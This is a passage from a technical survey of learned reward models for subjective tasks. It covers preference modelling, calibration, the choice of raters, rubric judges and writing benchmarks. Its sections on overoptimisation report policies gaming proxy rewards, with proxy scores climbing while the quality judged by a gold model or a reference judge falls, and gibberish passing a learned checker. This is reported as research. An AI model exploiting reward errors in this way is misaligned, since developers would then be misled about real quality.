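# Learned reward models for tasks without checkable answers: calibration, human judgement and proof of real gains

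## How a learned reward trains a model when no answer can be checked

Reinforcement learning trains a language model, called the policy, by scoring its responses and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For some tasks, such as maths problems, a computer program can score a response by checking for the correct answer. A short story, an essay or a web page has no correct answer, and its quality depends on what people think of it. Developers who want to train on these tasks therefore build a second model, the reward model, to predict human raters' judgements, and use its predictions as the scores.

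The reward for maths problems can be very simple. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) used a reward of 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes how a program computes this kind of reward. It separates the response's reasoning from its final answer, compares the answer with a reference, and returns 1 or 0. The same paper notes that recent advances in this style of training have stayed largely within subjects where such a check is possible.

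*Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) points out that no single objective number represents the value of a generated text. Researchers once used word overlap with a human-written reference as the reward, and got models that produced broken prose with high overlap. Overlap also becomes less informative as the writing improves. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The overlap measure ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from an ordinary supervised model, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

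The target judgement is the human verdict that the learned reward has to predict. To define it, developers must specify the raters, the question they answer and the conditions in which they view the work. The proxy score is the number that training raises.

Even in maths, where rules can check answers, training can collapse when a learned model does the scoring. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) compared a rule-based answer checker with one that relied on a fine-tuned model of 1.5 billion parameters, which had performed strongly in static tests. GPT-4o, a stronger general language model from OpenAI, served as the reference judge and was not used to train the policy; no humans judged the responses. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o scored responses to 1,000 training questions. The rule-based checker's rewards stayed close to GPT-4o's scores throughout. The fine-tuned checker's rewards diverged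 from them after about 450 training iterations, GPT-4o's scores dropped steeply towards the end, and training collapsed. Most of the responses that wrongly passed were a single symbol or gibberish.

### The training loop

The training loop begins with people comparing outputs. Stiennon and colleagues showed paid labellers a Reddit post with two summaries and asked which was better, and they released 64,832 such comparisons. People do not always agree on which summary is better. On a subset of the pairs, labellers matched the researchers' choice 77% of the time, and the researchers matched one another 73% of the time.

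Next comes the reward model, which starts as a copy of a language model with one added output, a single number r for each response. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between the two responses' scores. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the labellers' choices. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeller's choice, so it is 0.13 when the model gives that choice 0.88 and 2.13 when it gives 0.88 to the other response. The formula uses only score differences, so the scores have no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so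 that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0.

The policy can now train on the reward model's scores. Suppose a prompt asks for the last page of a story about a lighthouse keeper. The policy writes four versions, A to D, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean raters should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over D 92% of the time.

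| Response | Score | Score minus group mean (0.75) | Score minus mean of the other three | Score minus group mean, divided by standard deviation (0.90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | +1.25 | +1.67 | +1.39 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.28 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.28 |
| D | −0.5 | −1.25 | −1.67 | −1.39 |

The policy trains on each response's advantage rather than its raw score. The advantage is how far the score lies above or below the average for the other responses to the same prompt. The three responses other than A average 0.33, so A's advantage is 1.67. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) applied this leave-one-out calculation to training on human feedback. It uses less memory than older methods, which estimate the average with a separate value model that is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a similar method,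 group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the mean score of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its experiments used 64 sampled responses per question.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how widely the scores are spread. If the four scores were a hundred times closer together, at 0.020, 0.010, 0.005 and −0.005, the last column would be the same. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* criticises the division because it gives extra weight to questions where the scores hardly vary. In maths, those are the questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With a learned reward, they would include prompts where the reward model can barely separate the responses, and its noise on those prompts would count as much as a clear difference elsewhere.

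The update then changes the policy's parameters so that the tokens (words or pieces of words) in A and B become more likely and those in C and D less likely, in proportion to the advantages. At this stage, A gains because the reward model gave it the highest score, regardless of what a reader would think of the lighthouse story. The policy then writes responses to new prompts and the cycle repeats, thousands of times in a long run.

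One term holds the policy back. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point: take the responses that the policy now produces, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero when nothing has changed. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from each response's score:

R = r − β log(probability under the policy / probability under the starting model)

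If training has made response A twenty times as probable as it was, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the score falls from 2.0 to 1.7. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* drops the penalty for maths, on the grounds that a rule-based check stays correct however far the policy moves. The penalty remains standard with learned rewards because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy may otherwise exploit the reward model's errors. The strength of the penalty varies a good deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic set the coefficient at 0.001 and thought the penalty might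 be wholly unnecessary.

### Calibration and accuracy

The Bradley–Terry probabilities are forecasts that can be checked against raters' choices. A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, the standard definition that *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) sets out for classifiers. If a calibrated reward model gives each of 100 stories a 0.8 chance of approval, human raters should approve about 80 of them. For pairs, the probability depends on the difference in scores. A difference of 1.39 corresponds to a probability of 0.8, so raters should choose the higher-scoring response in about 80 of every 100 pairs with that difference.

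Accuracy, unlike calibration, measures how often the reward model orders a pair as the raters did, regardless of the probability it assigned. Suppose two reward models each order 70 of 100 pairs correctly. If one gives its preferred response a probability of 0.7 every time, it is perfectly calibrated, while one that gives 0.99 every time is very overconfident. Doubling all of a model's scores also leaves its accuracy unchanged but pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A model that gives 0.5 for every pair, with the two responses in random order, is perfectly calibrated but provides no signal for training the policy.

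Bai and colleagues checked their reward models against the choices of human crowdworkers. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The researchers concluded that a given reward would predict how often people prefer a response, provided that the users resembled the crowdworkers, the responses resembled the training data, and the scores lay within the range they had studied. Reinforcement learning tends to break the last two conditions because it trains a model to produce responses that score higher than before.

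### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy score keeps rising but the target judgement falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed it when they optimised policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labellers to compare the resulting summaries with human-written references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers preferred the summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher predicted scores went with worse summaries.

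Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on held-out examples of the same task. According to Lambert in *Lecture 9* of his course on the subject, an overoptimised policy improves at the proxy even on held-out prompts, but the proxy no longer matches what people wanted.

Human labels are too expensive for tracing the whole curve many times. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, of which they held out a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold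 model. All the language models came from the GPT-3 series, so the measurements are dated, but later work still builds on the shape of the curves.

They optimised in two ways. Reinforcement learning was one. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training of the policy: it writes n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept as the answer. The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from n alone, as log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the gold score set to 0 at the start, the curves that fitted were:

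Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α governs the early gain and β the later loss. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β, where the gold reward is no higher than before optimisation. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak lies at a KL divergence of 6.25 and the return to zero at 25. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gradually. Gao and colleagues warn that its formula probably fails close to the origin, where it has infinite slope. They chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, so its fit at the far end was a prediction.

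Larger proxies had a smaller β and lost less of the gold score. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion. This surprised Gao and colleagues, who had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster. The KL penalty limited how far the policy diverged, but it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. They compared this effect to stopping the run early and cautioned that the result might depend on their settings.

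The gold model always labelled the higher-scoring response in a pair as the better one, however small the margin. Its labels didn't show how close each comparison was, so the proxies trained on them were miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues later corrected this by rescaling each proxy's scores to match the gold model's graded probabilities on validation data. The correction didn't change which responses best-of-n selected, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. A proxy can therefore be calibrated on held-out comparisons while the gold score of the responses it selects still rises and then falls as n grows.

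No human judged the outputs in these experiments, and a riddle from the paper shows why that matters: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and showed overoptimisation, as the proxy score rose to 0.90 while the gold score fell to −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole as a structural vulnerability that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, though most people would prefer the sponge. A single riddle proves little, and the paper notes that individual questions do not follow the averaged curves cleanly. But the curves only measure the gap between a small proxy model and a larger gold model of the same family, so they cannot reveal errors that both models share. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that the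 experiments do not measure the gap between the labels and what people actually intend.

Later work has extended the curves without closing that gap. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that train on preference pairs with no separate reward model. They used GPT-4 as the judge and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, with half the error of a quadratic.

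Developers measure a reward model's calibration on a particular set of responses, usually collected before training starts, and with particular judges. If the reward model's forecasts of 0.8 came true 80% of the time on those responses, a developer can reasonably trust its forecasts on similar ones. But training then produces responses unlike those, selected because the reward model scores them highly. The central question is what a developer can and cannot infer about the trained model from a good calibration figure.

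## Choosing whose judgement the reward should predict

Developers need to decide which judgement the reward model should predict before they collect labels, because verdicts can change with who the raters are, how long they take and what question they answer. They have to choose expert or lay raters, a first glance or a careful reading, one person's taste or a group average, comparisons or scores, and an overall verdict or separate criteria.

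### Expert and lay readers

Expert and lay readers can have opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 readers from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers. Each compared pairs of short literary excerpts, one by an MFA-trained writer and one by a language model. Both excerpts in a pair imitated the same well-known author, and readers did not know which was which. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the MFA readers strongly preferred the human writing on quality, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (values below 1 favour the human text). The general readers preferred the AI writing, with an odds ratio of 1.82. A reward that predicted the general readers' judgements would therefore have favoured the AI writing, even though the MFA readers thought it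 was worse.

The results also depended on the question readers were asked. General readers showed no significant preference when they judged which excerpt was closer to the author's style. The gap between the groups changed with the model. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI writing on quality, with predicted win rates of 58% among MFA readers and 70% among general readers.

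Lay and expert judges seem to look for different qualities. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, lay judges explained their choices mainly by flow, clarity and organisation, while experts discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives and literary devices. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled the preferences of 101 people across 1,471 stories and found a similar division between a mainly non-expert group that valued readability and a mainly expert group that valued thematic development and rhetorical variety.

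Expert labels also gave a more consistent target. For the quality of prompted writing, kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.41 among the MFA readers and 0.08 among the general readers. A reward trained on the general readers' labels could learn their overall preference for AI text but very little about what the next reader would choose. However, the experts were a narrow group of 28 people from leading American programmes, who had also written the human excerpts, although none judged their own.

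### Individual taste and the agreement ceiling

Professional designers often disagree with each other. In *DesignPref*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2025) asked 20 of them to compare mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. There were four screens for each of 100 descriptions, which makes 600 pairs. Every designer judged every pair, giving 12,000 comparisons. On average, two designers chose the same screen 62.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.248, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

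Agreement averaged 72% for forms but 54% to 57% for login screens, media players, camera screens and pages of terms. Thirteen of the designers later explained their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly, and GPT-5 sorted the explanations into themes. The designers disagreed over whether screens should be calm with few options or dense, over light and dark colours, and over decorative images. More careful labelling would probably not remove such differences.

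The paper reports a pairwise disagreement rate of at least 96% for 28.5% of the comparisons, which cannot be right as worded. With 20 raters, even a 10–10 split means that only 100 of the 190 pairs of raters disagree, or 53%.

Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy of any model that does not know whose choice it is predicting. Suppose 100 designers compare two login screens, and 70 prefer A while 30 prefer B. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7. Its best prediction for a designer drawn at random is always A, which is right 70% of the time. Two designers drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so a model can match individual raters more often than they match one another.

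Across a whole dataset, the ceiling is the average share of raters in the majority. DesignPref's 62.4% agreement implies a ceiling between about 62% and 75%. It would be 75% if the designers split in the same proportion on every pair, and 62% if they were either unanimous or evenly split on each pair.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports average majorities among human raters of 63% in the MultiPref dataset, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries. These figures are rough because each pair had only about four to eight raters. If four raters chose at random, the average majority would be 69%. MultiPref's figure is below that, probably because of how ties were treated or pairs were selected.

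Peng and colleagues tested whether a model does better when it learns one designer's taste. They fine-tuned UIClip, a small model that scores a screenshot against a written description, and measured how often it predicted individual designers' choices on held-out pairs.

| Model | Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled UIClip | All 20 designers, with strength of preference | 57.45% |
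| Personalised UIClip | One designer, with strength of preference | 60.16% |
| Personalised UIClip | One designer, winner only | 57.24% |
| GPT-5 | None | 57.70% |
| GPT-5 | Eight examples of the designer's past choices | 58.89% |

The best personalised models beat the pooled model despite using a twentieth of the data. The gain was modest, about 65 of the 2,400 test judgements, and it disappeared when the personalised models learned only from which screen had won. The pooled model scored below even the lower estimate of the ceiling, so disagreement among the designers cannot explain all its errors. It probably also missed preferences that the designers shared.

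### Scores, criteria and changes of mind

The designers in DesignPref also rated the strength of each preference, as "better" or "much better". One used the stronger label for 0.17% of pairs and another for 93.67%. Alpha fell to 0.104 on these four-way labels. A plain comparison avoids differences in how people use a scale, but it discards information about the strength of a preference. That information helped the personalised models, each of which had to learn only one designer's use of the scale.

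Numerical scores raise the same difficulty. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how often the language model LLaMA-3.1-8B gave business proposals the same score as each of nine human experts, on six criteria. Without examples, it matched one expert 33.78% of the time and another 2.33%. Fine-tuning on each expert's own scores moved the range to 21.51–45.92%. These figures show how far each expert was from the model's default scoring. They do not directly measure how often the experts agreed with one another, which the paper does not report.

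Results also varied by criterion. When Lin and colleagues edited the model's parameters to imitate each expert, its scores exactly matched the expert's an average of 36% of the time for technical validity, 34% for market size and 4% for innovativeness. They suggest that criteria are easier when the proposal contains the evidence, though market size, like innovativeness, often depends on outside knowledge. Random guessing on a ten-point scale would match about 10% of the time, so the model may have been scoring innovativeness consistently too high or too low, which would not have counted against it in a comparison.

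Adding the experts' own stated criteria to the background information used for editing lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts and raised it for one. The experts had written these criteria after the original scoring, so Lin and colleagues suspect that some were rationalisations. A developer who trains on a rubric should check it against the expert's verdicts, even when the expert wrote it.

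Experts can also change their minds. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not state how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. If larger samples show similar drift, a rater's own inconsistency would limit how well personalised models can predict their scores too.

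The reward's target also depends on how long the judges look at each example. Each designer in DesignPref made 600 comparisons in about 90 minutes, or about nine seconds a pair. The designers did not judge the same screens again with more time, so the study cannot show how many verdicts would change. A reward trained on these labels predicts quick reactions, so a developer who cares about how an interface feels after a week of use needs different labels.

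### Rankings, comments, sketches and direct edits

Designers rarely choose between two finished screens in their normal work. *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers mostly at Apple, tested whether feedback closer to that work makes better training data. The participants were 21 professional designers with two to more than 30 years of experience. The language model Qwen2.5-Coder generated 32 web pages for each of about 200 descriptions, and the researchers kept the eight per description that UIClip scored highest.

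Each designer spent 10.5 minutes on each of four forms of feedback: choosing the better of two pages, writing comments, marking regions of a page with notes (which the study calls sketching), and editing the page in design software. The designers produced 1,460 annotations, and the researchers turned each one into a pair of versions, one of them preferred. Six members of the research team then chose the better version in a sample of the pairs, without knowing the designer's preference or the form of feedback.

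| Feedback | Annotations | Preferred version | Researchers' agreement | Generator trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | Page the designer chose | 49.2% | No improvement |
| Comments | 152 | Language model's rewrite | 57.3% | No improvement |
| Sketches | 181 | Language model's rewrite | 63.6% | Improved, highest rating |
| Direct edits | 64 | Designer's edited page | 76.1% | Improved |

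Wu and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of label quality and conclude that giving designers more control reduces noise, but the pairs also differed in difficulty. A ranking compared two separate pages that had both passed UIClip's filter, while an edit compared a page with its repaired version, where the better one is likely to be more obvious. For comments and sketches, the language model's rewrite was assumed to be an improvement, though the designer had not chosen between the two versions, so some of the disagreement there may come from poor rewrites.

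The reward model was a version of UIClip that had not previously trained on human preferences. Wu and colleagues trained a separate copy on each form of feedback, changing only the last layer. The loss for each pair was:

L = max(0, s₋ − s₊ + m)

Here s₊ is the score of the preferred screen, s₋ is the score of the other, and m is a margin of 0.01. The loss reaches zero once the preferred screen leads by the margin. It teaches the model to rank screens but, unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, does not turn score differences into probabilities. The designers had judged only pages that passed the filter, so the researchers added pairs from the full range of pages, which UIClip itself labelled. The sampling probability was 0.5, so UIClip rather than a designer labelled about half the training pairs.

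To train the interface generator, Wu and colleagues produced about 400,000 pages from 11,600 descriptions and scored them with the reward model. For each description, they trained the generator to favour the highest-scoring page over a random alternative. The same six researchers then made 405 blind comparisons between the outputs of six generators. The sketch-trained and edit-trained generators beat the original model, with no significant difference between the two. The ranking-trained generator did not improve, although it had almost six times as many annotations as the sketch-trained one.

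In a second round of human comparisons, the reward trained on 181 sketches also improved two other Qwen models, so a small set of expert feedback can be useful. One of them, Qwen3-Coder, significantly outperformed GPT-5 after this training. But six researchers in human–computer interaction judged the final screenshots, without the 21 designers. The study shows that the designers' feedback produced screens these researchers preferred, but it didn't test whether the designers themselves approved of them.

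### Averages, soft labels and separate raters

When several people label the same pair, developers often reduce their votes to a majority label. If seven of ten raters choose A, the label becomes 1, as if all ten had agreed. A soft label would be 0.7. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss on that soft label is lowest when A's score is 0.85 higher than B's, which gives A a 0.7 probability of being preferred. Training on the majority label keeps pushing the scores further apart, much as winner-only labels did with the proxies of Gao and colleagues. Training on all ten votes as separate examples has the same optimum as training on the soft label, so developers can use the average instead.

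*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that soft labels should be the normal training target, because the spread of human answers is part of what the model has to predict. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that soft labels can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But the gains can be small. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of human labels for sexism in Arabic comments, training on soft labels or individual annotators' labels changed where the predictions matched people more than it changed the overall level of agreement.

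Soft labels also hide the reason for a split. Two nearly identical stories might divide raters evenly because nobody can tell them apart. A minimalist story and an ornate one might do the same because half the raters love each style. Both pairs get a label of 0.5, and a Bradley–Terry model learns equal scores for both. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, address this by predicting a mean score r and a standard deviation s for each response:

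P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 point higher, the probability is 0.92 when both standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.64 when both are 2. Comparisons alone cannot determine the means and standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves every probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add two labels for each response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low and a high threshold. In their experiments, other reward models or language-model judges supplied these labels, so the estimated spread did not come from human raters alone.

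Halpern and colleagues preserve disagreement among raters by training several reward models. In a perfectly calibrated set, if 70% of raters prefer A, models with 70% of the total weight score A higher. The researchers compared their sets with the theoretical best single reward, which always scores the majority's choice higher. On a 70–30 split, that reward counts as 100% for A, an error of 0.3, or 0.09 when squared. Sets of only two to four models had a lower squared error than this single reward on all four datasets tested, three with human labels and one with model-generated scores.

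If 70% of users prefer sparse screens and 30% prefer dense ones, a single reward can still predict the 0.7 correctly through the Bradley–Terry formula, but a policy trained to maximise that reward will tend to give everyone sparse screens. Soft labels make the predictions better calibrated but don't help the minority. Developers who want to serve both groups need separate rewards and policies, or one policy that takes the user's preference as an input. That takes more data. DesignPref trained each of its personalised models on 360 comparisons from one designer.

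Developers can resolve some disagreements by making the prompt more specific. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators often split over length, format and how a model should refuse a request. If one rater wants a summary for a phone screen and another wants one for a report, the developer can state the intended use in the prompt and collect the labels again. Averaging is reasonable when raters share a goal and differ mainly through noise, but lasting differences of taste call for separate rewards. Developers need each rater's individual votes to tell these cases apart, so they should store the votes with a rater identifier rather than keep only the majority label, from which the votes cannot be recovered.

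## Building the reward model and testing it before training

Once developers have chosen whose judgement to predict and collected the labels, they choose a form for the reward. It can be a model that outputs a single number, a judge that reasons before giving a verdict, a judge that applies a rubric, or a tournament in which a judge compares several responses at once. Each has its own drawbacks and typical errors. Developers can test any of them on held-out human judgements before training starts, but a good test result only weakly predicts how training will go.

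### Forms of reward

A scalar reward model, such as the one Stiennon and colleagues trained, gives each response a single number. It needs the least compute of the options because it generates no text. However, it doesn't explain its scores, and it easily learns surface features that correlate with preference in the training data. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar model on pairs of stories without controlling for length, and it scored the longer story higher in most cases.

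A reasoning judge writes an explanation before it scores a response or chooses between two. It may be a general language model with a prompt or a model fine-tuned on human comparisons. Generating the explanation adds time to every verdict. The judge's choice between two responses can also depend on their order, so Fein and colleagues showed each pair to their general-purpose judges in both orders and averaged the results.

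A rubric judge checks a response against written criteria and adds up the results by weight:

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here c is the score on a criterion and w is its weight. Suppose the rubric for the last page of the lighthouse story has three criteria: an irreversible decision by the keeper (weight 3), concrete description of the sea (weight 2) and an ending that doesn't state its moral (weight 1). A response that meets only the first and last criteria scores 4/6, or 0.67. Any other response that meets only those two also scores 0.67, even if the story is very different. If all the responses to a prompt get the same score, their advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

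*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a finer-grained version. Its baseline judge, Qwen3-8B, writes a yes or no for each criterion. The alternative applies a calibrated linear classifier, called a probe, to a frozen judge model and outputs the probability that the response meets the criterion. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 for the lighthouse story, its reward would be 0.72. Two responses would rarely tie under this method.

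The judge can also have information that the policy lacks. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the policy sees only a question, while the judge also sees a passage from the scientific or technical document the question is based on. The paper recommends this design wherever quality can be split into criteria that a judge can check one by one. A story's quality is harder to split this way. A rubric leaves out any quality that the person writing it forgot to list, and a policy may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without improving the story.

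A tournament directly compares responses to the same prompt. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), which trains models to write long research answers, gives the judge the question, a rubric and a group of responses. The judge must select a fixed number of winners, even if every response is poor or all are equally good. The result ranks the responses but doesn't show whether a reader would approve of any of them. A good response may also lose early to a better one, unless the tournament gives it further chances.

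The table compares the work needed to score 64 responses to one prompt, the group size used in *DeepSeekMath*.

| Form | Input | Output | Work for 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | Prompt and one response | One number | 64 scores, with no generated text |
| Reasoning judge | Prompt and one or two responses | Explanation, then a score or choice | 64 explanations if it scores responses singly |
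| Rubric judge | Prompt, response and weighted criteria | Verdict on each criterion, combined by weight | 640 verdicts for ten criteria checked separately |
| Tournament | Prompt, several responses and usually a rubric | Winners of each group | 21 comparisons in groups of four with one winner each |

The forms also overlap. A judge can read the whole rubric at once and return a single score, as one baseline in *Tournament-GRPO* does. That cuts the 640 verdicts to 64 but doesn't show which criteria a response failed.

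### What developers report using

Several leading developers now use rubrics in training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though it notes that developers often document these practices only partly. GLM-5's criteria for chat and role-play data include expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues.

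Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses pass-or-fail checks for maths, code and logic puzzles. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model, reports that for creative writing and other subjective tasks, it compares pairs of its own responses using internal rubrics.

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a similar change for tasks that are hard to verify. DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with rubric-guided data and a generative reward model, which reasons about a response before scoring it. The policy serves as this reward model, and reinforcement learning jointly trains it to write responses and to judge them. DeepSeek reports that this approach needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations.

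DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but its account of the reward model includes no figures for calibration or for accuracy against human raters. Both would be useful because the policy and judge are the same network. Each update that changes how the model writes can also change how it scores, so a calibration check from the start of training may not apply a week later. A separate, frozen judge avoids this problem, although the responses it scores will still change.

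### Tests on creative writing

Most tests of reward models measure accuracy on held-out pairs. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which measures accuracy on pairs where neither response contains obvious mistakes. Two creative writing instructors drafted the tasks, which cover 51 categories from poetry to product reviews. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each task, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or failure to follow the prompt.

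Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining responses from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The researchers kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs.

Four scalar reward models chose the annotators' preferred response 52.7% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Fourteen general language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%. Ying and colleagues cite 95% accuracy for reward models on the objective tasks in RewardBench, a general test that emphasises safety, factual errors and instruction-following. They conclude that existing reward models have mostly learned to spot objective errors.

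The averages hide some real differences. One scalar model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English, far above what chance would produce on 1,200 pairs. OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0% in Chinese, too far below 50% to be chance on 600 pairs, so it tended to disagree with the annotators. The large differences between genres are less informative. The scores for Chinese poetry are nearly all multiples of one-eleventh, so the category may contain only 11 pairs, and a score of 18.2% would then mean two correct answers.

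The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the others 840, so the test does not fully remove length as a clue. Two of the scalar models also have identical English scores in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Correcting it would probably move the 52.7% average by only a point or two, because it affects one of the eight figures in that average.

LitBench uses much more data and a different target judgement. Fein and colleagues collected human-written stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts and used upvotes as labels. Earlier stories have more time to gain votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the more popular story was posted later. They dropped pairs with an upvote difference below 25% and balanced the rest so that the preferred story was equally likely to be longer or shorter. This left 43,827 training pairs, all from before 2023, and 2,480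 more recent test pairs.

The best scalar model trained on these data had 8 billion parameters and predicted the more popular story 78% of the time. The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was right 73% of the time. Filtering the data carefully helped more than adding pairs. Small models trained on less carefully selected pairs levelled off at 65% with 395,000 pairs and 70% with 1.03 million.

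Upvotes are an imperfect measure of quality, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge, because they can also reflect humour, timing and an author's reputation. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and noticed that winning stories often had a twist or a surprising joke. A 78% score on Reddit votes may not carry over to predicting the judgement of literary editors.

*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test of 1,133 items. Each has one preferred story and three others, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Four language models ranked most of the stories and people checked the rankings. When the models strongly disagreed, people ranked the stories themselves. The labels may therefore retain some of the models' preferences.

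GPT-4o was the best existing model, at 66.3%. Several scalar models scored below 25%. Existing models did worse when a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the alternatives, which suggests a bias towards machine-written prose. A policy trained on such a reward could score higher while its writing becomes less like a person's.

Xia and colleagues then trained their own scalar models on about 100,000 pairs. Some labels came from readership figures, but many relied on assumptions about how the stories were made. In one set, the researchers assumed that a human original was better than a language model's deliberately flawed rewrite, and they checked this on just 20 samples. With the same training data, the choice of starting model made a difference of nearly 14 points. The version based on Qwen3-8B reached 75.0%, while the one based on Llama-3.1-8B reached 61.4%, below GPT-4o.

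### A test on graphic layouts

Layouts allow a cleaner comparison than stories because both versions can contain exactly the same text and images. *DesignSense* (Gopal, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a study from Adobe, collected 10,235 such pairs. Annotators could choose left, right, both good or both bad. Crowdworkers labelled about 80% of the pairs and the researchers labelled the rest. The researchers held out 1,000 pairs for testing. In a pilot, five annotators agreed with one another 81% of the time on left versus right and 56% of the time when all four answers were available.

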